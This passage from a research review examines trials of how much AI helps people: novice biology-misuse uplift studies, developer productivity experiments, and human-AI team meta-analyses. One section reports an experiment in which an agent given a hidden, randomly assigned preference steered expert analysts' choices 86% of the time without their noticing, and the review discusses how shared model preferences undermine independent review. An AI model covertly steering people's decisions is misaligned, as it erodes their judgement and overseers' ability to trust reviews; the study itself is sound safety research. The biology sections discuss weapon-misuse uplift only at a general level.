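The group with AI did better on every row, but only by one or two people. If AI had no effect, a lead at least as large as the one on the first attempt would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. With five people in each group, a statistically significant result would require something like four successes against none.

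Participants in both groups, including the "internet only" controls, also got brief guidance from an expert when they were stuck. This let the researchers see how people handled the later stages, but the trial can't show how many would have finished alone. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy for controls to reveal much uplift. Active Site's core sequence, by contrast, was too hard.

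The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video and got confident instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The text-based o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down. The researchers recommend splitting future tasks into independent segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. If Active Site had given everyone healthy cells before virus production, it could have measured separately how much AI helped with that task.

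### Why the written and laboratory results differ

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. On the written tests, the confidence interval corresponds to a 2.4- to 5.3-fold rise in accuracy. The laboratory estimate for a typical task has an upper limit of 2.62-fold, so the two intervals barely overlap. The choice of models doesn't explain the gap either, since both studies offered leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

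The simplest explanation is that novices could submit an AI's written answers, whereas in the laboratory they had to understand its advice and carry it out. On the pathogen test, novices with AI scored 41.3% and the AI models alone averaged 41.1%, as one would expect if the novices mostly passed on the models' answers.

Written questions also leave less for the novice to do, because an expert has already noticed what matters, described it in the right terms and, in many tests, listed the possible answers. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong and then describe it to the AI. Hong and colleagues argue that novices may not know which follow-up questions to ask and may not recognise a bad answer. Even in the written study, novices with AI were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident. In a laboratory, a confident mistake can waste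 days.

Hong and colleagues found that neither heavier use of the AI nor uploading more images predicted success at cell culture, and they see this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success. The evidence is weak. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are compatible with a large benefit. People who were struggling may also have asked the AI more questions, which would hide any benefit.

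Many researchers would explain the laboratory result by tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing or watching. The evidence for this is mixed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which fits the explanation. But AI helped most clearly with cell culture, the task on which the researchers expected tacit knowledge to matter most.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the participants' conversations with the AI. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. The cloning results are consistent with this, since people with AI requested materials sooner than the control group did but were no quicker to request the correct ones.

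How long the laboratory result stays informative depends on what held the novices back. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those in the trial. If bad advice was the main obstacle, more of the people given AI should succeed at cloning in a new trial. Better advice would help less if the main obstacle was noticing problems or handling equipment. Only another laboratory trial can distinguish these possibilities, because grading the advice doesn't show whether a novice could follow it.

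### What the trials support about real attackers

The written study supports the claim that AI gives novices answers they would otherwise need from a specialist. The need for such expertise is one barrier to making a biological weapon, and AI had lowered that barrier by mid-2025. The study doesn't measure how many of those novices could then do the work.

The laboratory trial supports a narrower but more practical claim that mid-2025 models did not give inexperienced people working alone a very large average advantage over eight weeks. Active Site supplied the materials and equipment, simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to combine the steps into a single process. A real project would therefore be harder with or without AI, but AI might also help with the planning and organisation that the trial left out.

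Real attackers could also work for longer than paid students, in teams or with outside help, and they might learn to use AI better than people who had taken a four-hour course. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), accepts that such trials may underestimate what people could do with a model in the real world, but also reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. That was reasonable, given that experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it.

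The control group's results matter in themselves because, as METR points out, people had disagreed widely about what novices could do in a laboratory without AI. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells, and five people completed all three core tasks. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals therefore risk relying too much on inexperience as a protection. The control group's success at cell culture gives this argument some support, but its low success rates on the later tasks show that basic skills don't take most novices far in two months.

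Uplift in a trial also doesn't translate directly into a change in risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. One reason to expect risk to rise less than fivefold is that accidents and trained biologists can cause outbreaks too, not just novices using AI.

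The evidence on trained people comes only from written work. In a 2026 Anthropic trial with 33 participants, biologists with doctorates planned catastrophic scenarios and scored 0.64 on average with AI, compared with 0.37 with only the internet. The difference was significant, although the graders judged none of the plans fully workable. Trained biologists can recognise bad advice and already know how to use the equipment, so the obstacles that held back Active Site's novices may matter less for them. A trial of novices therefore can't rule out that AI seriously increases what experts could do. METR expects trials of expert teams to be much harder to run.

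Even the novice baseline is hard to keep up to date. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. METR proposes running a new trial about every six months, separately from the testing of each model before release. Most of the costs are fixed, so letting participants use one more model adds little to the total. But developers can't withdraw a model that anyone can already download, so evidence that such a model is dangerous would have to come before its release.

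## Trials of software developers and other professionals

Unlike people who have never worked in a laboratory, professionals who use AI every day have to give up their normal way of working to do a trial's tasks without it, and many refuse. METR had this problem when it repeated a trial of software developers, and it has been looking for ways to measure what AI adds when few people will work without it.

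### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, which recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could still use search engines, some of which use AI.

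The trial randomised tasks rather than people, so it compared developers with themselves. It also fixed the list of tasks beforehand, which avoided a weakness of earlier workplace studies. Those studies counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), which can rise simply because AI writes wordier code or people split their work into smaller pieces.

The developers completed 246 tasks. To allow for differences in difficulty, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

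log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε,

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time needed without AI, and ε is random variation. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The unadjusted difference was 34%, partly because chance had assigned slightly longer tasks to the AI condition (an average forecast of 116 minutes, compared with 106).

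The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they still believed that it had cut it by 20%.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five. The developers knew their code very well, the projects were large, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that maintainers rely on. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They probably used it too much because they overestimated how much it helped. Developers broke the ban on AI in only 3 of the 54 screen recordings checked, so contamination was not a serious problem.

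Lack of practice is harder to rule out. The only developer initially recorded as having more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. A second developer later reported having understated their experience, and including their tasks lowered the estimate for experienced users to about zero. With only 16 developers in the study, one person can substantially change a subgroup's result.

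The trial is good evidence that early-2025 AI tools slowed these maintainers on their own projects. It is weaker evidence about maintainers in general, because the interval's lower end is close to zero and the interval widens when the calculation accounts for which developers happened to be sampled. It doesn't show that AI slows people who are new to a project, and several of the likely explanations for the slowdown suggest that it wouldn't.

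Although the developers were wrong about the average effect, they had some idea of which tasks suited AI. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had forecast that it would save at least a third of their time. Developers who can choose which tasks to include in a trial can therefore change its result.

### The follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Its 57 participants worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and gives reasons for distrusting them.

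| Participants | Hourly pay | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates from the second trial suggest that AI saved developers time, but neither is statistically significant. METR (2026) believes, mostly because of what participants told it, that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before. It considers the trial very weak evidence for the size of the change.

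The main problem was that more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR in surveys that they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, even though, at $50 an hour, doing such a task by hand would have earned $1,000 instead of $100. METR thinks cutting the pay from $150 an hour also made people more reluctant, but less than their growing expectations of AI did.

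Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the slow ones, the remaining tasks would make unaided work look faster than it is. Recording time was also difficult, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent ran. Someone who divides an hour equally between supervising agents on two tasks may record 60 minutes for each instead of 30.

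### How withheld tasks change the result

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that AI would save 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 60% on the other half. The true average saving is 35%. If the developer withholds 40% of the tasks with the large saving, the trial receives 50 of the first kind for every 30 of the second, and the measured average is

(50 × 10% + 30 × 60%) / 80 = 29%.

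If the developer withholds 80% of the tasks with the large saving, the measured average falls to 18%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds. The first trial supports this, since developers' forecasts identified the tasks on which AI performed relatively well. The size of the underestimate is unknown, because the 30% to 50% figure is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks they withheld.

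Withheld tasks alone probably don't hide a very large effect among the people who took part. Suppose the new participants' 4% time saving is correct for the tasks they submitted, but they withheld one task in five, and AI would have saved 60% on each of those. Their overall saving would be 15%. To reach 35%, they would have had to withhold more than half their tasks, whereas METR thinks the problem affected only a minority. AI's effect on the developers who didn't take part is more uncertain, and they may well be the people who benefit most from it.

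METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, which might persuade more developers to take part. These trials would become more expensive as AI improves, because the half of the work done without AI would take longer relative to the half done with it.

### Fixed tasks and assigning people to one condition

Researchers can stop participants from selecting tasks by giving everyone the same one. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an early example, in which programmers had to build a simple web server as quickly as possible. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 55.8% faster. Becker and colleagues object that such a task is unlike most software work and that a model's training data probably includes many similar programs. A fixed-task trial also can't measure how AI affects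 people working on code they know well, and that familiarity may be a large part of why AI slowed down METR's maintainers.

A ban on AI is also hard to enforce when the task is fixed. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to program a variant of noughts and crosses. They gave half the students an agent that edited their code directly. They gave the other half a chatbot limited to short, generic snippets instead of banning AI, partly because participants often break such bans. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about how their own code worked.

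The trial compares two ways of using AI, so it can't show how either compares with working unaided. But when all the students had to extend their programs using only the limited chatbot, those who had used the agent kept little of their lead, a drawback that completion times don't capture.

A trial can instead assign each person to work with or without AI on everything. Developers then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, because they know in advance which condition applies. *One Developer Is All You Need* cites an average gain of 26%, mostly among junior developers, in a trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. As Becker and colleagues point out, that trial counted pull requests, so it doesn't directly show how much faster people did the same work.

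METR expects more refusals under this design, since half the participants would have to give up AI for all their tasks instead of some. The design also needs more people. If METR had split its 57 developers into two equal groups and compared their averages, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

### Estimates from usage records

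Researchers can study records of how people use AI at work without asking anyone to stop using it. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff had spent. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times the time spent, depending on the person.

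The human baseline in this method is a language model's guess. METR checked the guesses against only 34 human estimates. The guesses were typically within a factor of two or three of those estimates, and were more often too high than too low. The records also leave out tasks for which people didn't use Claude Code. If somebody spends four hours coding at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings, they do in eight hours what would have taken 20 without AI, so the speedup for the whole day is 2.5 rather than 4.

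Even a perfect estimate of the time saved would overstate the benefit, because people take on different work once AI makes it faster to do. In a sample of one staff member's pull requests, nearly half the estimated unaided time was for work they would not have done without AI.

METR (2026) illustrates the problem with an engineer who spends eight hours a day writing four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The engineer still divides the day equally and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. There are two ways to calculate the gain:

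- The old day's work now takes 6 hours instead of 8, and 8 / 6 is a gain of 33%.
- The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, and 12 / 8 is a gain of 50%.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) puts the gain in value between these two figures, provided people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, the gain in value is 41%. The range widens as AI improves. When AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, the gain is 67% on the old work, 124% in value and 200% on the new work. Usage records describe the new work, so they become a poorer guide to value as models improve. Epoch AI likewise treats its estimate for the main contributors to OpenAI's Codex, another coding agent, as an upper bound on the time saved.

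Counts of finished code raise a similar difficulty. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a note for METR (2026), Kwa estimated the effect on researchers' total output. If output is proportional to (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β), and β is 0.5 because researchers spend about half their time coding, then eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If β were a third, output would only double. Kwa is unsure of the right value, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

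Company records can provide a comparison group if some firms start using AI before others. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used this approach with 300 million work events from 718 firms. They found that AI increased coding productivity but firms' software output did not rise to match. When developers used AI agents, colleagues took longer to review the code and asked for more revisions. A trial that times individual developers could easily miss this bottleneck. However, firms chose when to adopt AI, and early adopters may have been changing in other ways.

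Studies also disagree because they measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on coding assistants, while a typical study used five.

### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys are much cheaper than trials and can include people who would never agree to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable AI made their work, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

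Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusually strong views on AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the resulting work of only two of them, and judged that both had exaggerated.

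Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was under way. The developers in that trial believed something similar, that AI had cut their time by 20%, which is a speed-up of 1.25, but the trial measured a slowdown. The survey covered different people and kinds of work, so its respondents could still be right, but agreement between two sets of self-reports doesn't show that either is accurate. Researchers also can't correct later surveys by subtracting the first trial's error of about 40 percentage points, because the error may have changed along with the tools.

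Self-reports are better evidence of what people will agree to do. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this figure unreliable, but it may help explain why not everyone accepted $50 an hour to work without AI.

### Comparing newer AI with older AI

If nobody will work without AI, researchers can still compare people using the newest model with a control group using an older one. This design makes recruiting easier, but it measures only what the newer model adds over the older one.

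In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, which made it possible to compare developers' work with and without the model. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. This comparison removes the effect of changes common to both groups, such as holidays. The share of pull requests merged (accepted into a project) within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

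This result does not fully support the claim in the study's title. Before the release of Fable 5, its future users already got 92.7% of their pull requests merged, so no model could have raised the rate by more than 7.3 points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who opened the request had also merged it in 95% of cases, usually without anyone else's approval. A merge therefore showed that the developer was satisfied, but it was little evidence that the code was better or had taken less time.

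Many of the developers also made limited use of the new model. Fable 5 had been available for only three days when the suspension began, and after access returned, only 27% of their pull requests named it. Hua also examined ordinary model upgrades. After these, developers who switched had 2.4% more pull requests merged per week than those who didn't. The interval ran from −4.9% to +10.2%, so the data don't rule out a worthwhile gain.

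A randomised trial with harder tasks and a better outcome measure could avoid most of these problems, but it still couldn't show how much AI helps in total. Researchers could try to estimate the total by starting from the last good trial with an unaided group and multiplying the effects of successive models. The errors would compound, however. If each of three comparisons has a 20% margin of error, the margin for the whole chain is about 37%, assuming independent errors. The tasks would also have to stay the same, but developers move on to different work when a new model makes the old work easy.

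### A trial whose participants were its authors

Researchers who need people willing to work without AI can serve as the participants themselves. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, June 2026) reports a small trial based on CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers by running their code. The best agents were already getting nearly every question right, so the researchers wanted to know how much an agent would help a person with the same kind of work.

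Five of the authors, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Each handled ten papers, five with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 working as an agent and five with web search but no AI. At least one person attempted each paper under each condition. Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it (95% confidence interval roughly 1.6 to 2.7, calculated from the reported standard error). The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 sessions without AI hit the three-hour limit unfinished, while none of the sessions with AI did.

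This arrangement avoided METR's main difficulty, since no participant could hold back the papers that looked painful to do by hand. But the participants knew what the study was testing and had an interest in the outcome, so their expectations were more likely than usual to affect their work. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They published detailed session logs and made sure that nobody attempted a paper they had come across while helping to select the set. Neither step can show how fast the authors would have worked if they had not cared about the result.

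The large time saving doesn't contradict METR's first trial. METR's developers were working on code they had maintained for years, while these participants had to install and run unfamiliar code, where an agent would be expected to help most. The study measured time but not accuracy because the researchers had no independently verified results to check the reproductions against. In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, the participant only started the agent, which then did all the work, so the ratio mostly compares a person working alone with an agent working alone.

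## Comparing AI-assisted people with AI working alone

If participants start an agent and submit whatever it produces, a trial of people with AI mostly measures the AI. Researchers can check for this by running the same AI on the same tasks without a person. Suppose the AI alone scores 60%. If people with AI also score 60%, they may have just passed on its answers. If they score 45%, they used the AI badly or overruled it when it was right. Without the AI-alone condition, researchers can't detect either problem, and if the control group scored 30%, they would find uplift in both cases.

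AI-assisted baselines are hard to interpret because the score can reflect both the person's judgement and the assistant's help. *SciΠvot* (2026) tests whether models can match a senior scientist's judgement at turning points in AI-run research projects. For the human baseline, 13 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers read the project records and chose between two plans. They could ask an AI assistant, by default OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, to explain the records and the differences between the plans. They chose correctly in 182 of 248 cases (73.4%), where guessing would give 50%. Working out how much of this was their own judgement would require the assistant's score on the same cases and the score of similar researchers without an assistant.

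### What the experiments show on average

The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies, read them and extract the data. Both reviews measure effects in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

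| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI against the better of people or AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes that include AI alone | 370 | 171 |

If scores are normally distributed, a g of 0.53 puts the average person with AI at about the 70th percentile of people without it. But in both reviews, people with AI did worse on average than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

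Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 review measured the AI alone. The other 88% can't show whether people working with AI did better than the AI would have done alone, even if AI improved the people's work. The 54 may also be unusual. Leaving out eight outliers among them reduces the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20, which is still statistically significant.

The comparison is also slightly biased against people with AI, because it uses the higher of two measured averages, which tends to overestimate the true value. If people and AI perform equally well alone and each average has a standard error of 0.14 standard deviations (about right for 50 people), the higher average will exceed the true value by about 0.08 standard deviations on average. This bias could explain part, but not all, of the shortfall.

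In the 2024 review, combining people with AI lowered performance on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). On creative tasks, where they produced something such as a text or an image, the effect was positive but not significant (g = 0.19, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.48). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative tasks contain routine parts that people can leave to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the AI gave a complete answer and the person decided whether to accept it.

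The 2026 review found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The earlier review found no significant effect, but only three of its experiments had assigned the parts in advance. The newer finding comes from an exploratory analysis that tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number tested, so it justifies trials of divided work but not yet reorganising an office.

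In the 2024 results, the effect of combining people with AI depended most on which was stronger alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was stronger, people with AI outperformed people alone by g = 0.74 but fell short of the AI alone by g = 0.54. Based on these averages, access to a stronger AI appears to have closed a little under 60% of the gap between people and the AI.

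### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People can lose points by accepting an AI's wrong answer (over-reliance) or by rejecting a right one (under-reliance). Whether they improve on the AI's score alone depends on how well they judge which answers to accept.

In the experiment with fake hotel reviews and bird images, the AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks. With its help, people improved from 55% to 69% on the reviews and from 81% to 90% on the birds. If the person's errors and the AI's are independent, and people with AI always succeed when both would have been right alone and always fail when both would have been wrong, their score depends on the cases in which only one would have been right.

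On the reviews, these cases make up 48% of the total. Always siding with the AI would have been correct in 69% of them, but people chose correctly in only about 60%. On the birds, people chose correctly in about 86% of such cases, whereas always trusting themselves would have been correct in 61%. Vaccaro and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

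This gets harder as AI improves. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the person 70%, the person has to choose correctly in more than 89% of these cases to improve on the AI, so a reviewer who is quite good at spotting errors can still lower the score.

To find out whether people over-rely or under-rely on the AI, which the final score alone doesn't show, researchers can record each person's own answer, then the AI's advice, then the final answer. However, people who have already given an answer may defend it, so asking for one can change how much they rely on the advice. Researchers could measure this effect by asking a random half of the participants for a first answer and comparing the two groups' final answers.

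In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) isolated over-reliance by choosing questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Across five experiments with 3,132 participants, people with access to AI almost stopped saying they didn't know. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones made them follow the AI less and answer more accurately, so an AI-assisted baseline depends on how researchers pay the participants. The experiments can't show whether AI helps overall, because deferring to it on ordinary questions would often produce right answers.

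Even experts can do worse with a tool's help. An article in The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without an older kind of detection software. The six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it. Six people are too few to support a general rule, but the result fits the arithmetic above, since deferring to a weaker tool would hurt the best readers most.

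### Doctors using GPT-4

The best-known medical example is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024). Fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

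The researchers had refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, while the doctors had to write their own, so the AI-alone condition also measured the researchers' skill at prompting. Doctors who were simply given access to GPT-4 failed to get its best performance, but they might have succeeded with the researchers' prompt.

The same group then tested decisions about treatment and care, where doctors have to weigh risks against a patient's circumstances. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), a trial of 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it (interval 2.7 to 10.2). They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone (a difference of −0.9 points, interval −9.0 to 7.2). The model gave doctors a clear benefit in this trial and almost none in the earlier one, but doctors using it did not demonstrably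 outperform GPT-4 alone in either.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these trials provide little evidence about the size of today's effects. They also used written cases, in which somebody had already examined the patient and recorded what mattered. Doctors may contribute most at that earlier stage, and testing AI alone on written cases cannot measure that contribution.

### Analysts whose agent had a hidden preference

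Over-reliance is easy to define when a question has a right answer, but much expert work consists of choosing between defensible options. An Anthropic trial in October 2026 tested whether experts make these choices themselves when working with an agent.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave data on a fictional farming cooperative to 50 analysts who specialised in causal inference (estimating what effect something had). Using Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, the analysts estimated how much an advisory programme had raised productivity, then recommended whether to expand or end it.

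The analysts had to make four choices, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report, each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, while the cooperative's threshold for expansion was a gain of only 3% to 4%. The researchers used a virtual coin toss to decide which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each choice. The agent made an honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know that the researchers had assigned its preference.

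The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent supported it than when it didn't. This evidence is convincing because the agent's option was assigned at random. If the agent had been free to choose, analysts might have agreed with it simply because both had good reasons for the same option.

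KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent gave its view before the analysts did on 77% of the decisions. On 39% the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When they had taken a position and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). However, the four earlier coin tosses alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. That analysis was exploratory, but the mechanism is fairly clear, because the choices shaped the estimate behind the recommendation.

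When analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully measure its influence.

The trial's design limits how far the 86% can be generalised. It used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers also told the agent to take a side, and they registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Since both options were always defensible, accepting the agent's choice was a reasonable way to save time. The analysts might well have rejected a plainly bad suggestion.

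### AI-assisted experts as a check on AI

Although the experts deferred to the agent, their analyses had fewer serious errors than those of a comparison group that worked without AI. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, gives the rate of serious errors in method or code as 6% for analyses done with AI and 55% for those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. But the comparison isn't randomised, because the 11 recruits in the comparison group had chosen to work without AI, and the 95% confidence interval for the 55% runs from about 23% to 83%. If the difference is even partly due to the agent, it made the experts' work more reliable while determining most of their choices.

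An organisation that asks an expert to review an AI's analysis usually wants a second opinion, but it may not get one if the expert uses the same AI for the review. Suppose two analysts face four choices, each between two equally good options. If they decide independently, they will agree on all four about 6% of the time. If both use agents with the same preferences and follow those preferences 86% of the time, they will agree on all four about 33% of the time. A manager who took their agreement as independent confirmation would be mistaken, because much of it would come from the agents' shared preferences.

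Real agents have stable preferences. KIberblick reports that in a check without any assigned preference, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Teams that all use one model could therefore repeatedly reach the same conclusion without any of them testing the alternatives.

Deference to AI also affects human baselines. If experts use a model to write an answer key, the key may reflect that model's preferences on questions open to judgement, and the model will then score well against it. Evaluators can reduce the problem by having some experts work without AI or record their choices before consulting it. Herdağdelen and colleagues call for ways to measure deference, and their method would work outside the trial. A company could randomly vary its agent's preference in a sample of harmless test cases and see how often reviewers' conclusions changed with it. Independent reviewers'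 conclusions would hardly change.

An expert with AI may still be better than an unaided one at finding coding errors, where independence matters less. The 86% applies to choices between defensible options, and a separate study is needed to measure how often the same experts would notice that the AI was wrong.

### When AI alone beats the assisted person

When an AI does better alone than with a person, the person may have nothing to add. Alternatively, poor training, an awkward interface or the choice of tasks may have hidden what the person could contribute.

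The case that people add nothing is strongest for self-contained questions that the AI answers much better than they do. On most of the written biology tests, for example, novices with AI scored below the best model alone, so they would have done better to copy its answers. Elsewhere the person clearly matters. In its research on how people use Claude Code, Anthropic found that experts in the subject of a task succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings, whereas coding skill made no such difference. This evidence is observational, and the experts may have brought different tasks, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that people only relay what the model produces.

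The choice of tasks also skews the averages. The 2024 review could include only tasks that a person and an AI could each attempt alone, so it excluded work that needs both.

A randomised trial could distinguish the two explanations by adding two conditions to the usual ones. In one, the AI works alone from the participants' opening prompts. In the other, people get training and an interface that shows where the AI tends to fail. Suppose the AI scores 80% with the researchers' prompt and 72% with the participants' prompts, and untrained people with AI score 70%. Then 8 points of the 10-point shortfall come from the participants' weaker prompts, and 2 come from what they did with the answers.

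If the trained group scores only 80%, its members have learned to get good answers from the AI and leave them alone, so they add nothing on these tasks. If it reaches 88%, people can make a real contribution that the original trial didn't detect. Telling 88% from 80% reliably would take about 325 independent answers per condition, far more than the six cases in the first trial of doctors. The trial should also include tasks in which people have to find out something the AI hasn't been told. In their 2026 framework for misuse trials, Vaccaro and colleagues similarly recommend varying participants' familiarity with the model, the tools built around it and their opportunities to practise.

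An employer has to choose between removing people from the task and training them to use the AI. If people add nothing even after training, having them review every answer is an added expense and may lower quality, although the law or a client may still require someone to take responsibility. If trained people raise accuracy by 8 points, the employer has to decide whether the extra correct answers are worth their salaries. A trial with untrained users can't justify automation in that case, because it compares the AI with people who haven't yet learned to use it.

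For misuse, both explanations mean that a trial may understate the danger. In the invented example of a difficult technical task, AI gave novices an uplift of 3.5. But a novice who simply copied the AI's answers would have succeeded 45% of the time instead of 35%, an uplift of 4.5. If training would also reveal a hidden contribution, a practised attacker could do better still. Safety teams that test written tasks should therefore use the assisted novices' score or the AI's score alone, whichever is higher. For laboratory work that a language model can't carry out alone, the best substitute for the AI's score is that of participants who have practised with the model for months.

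## Reference points in safety thresholds for misuse and automation

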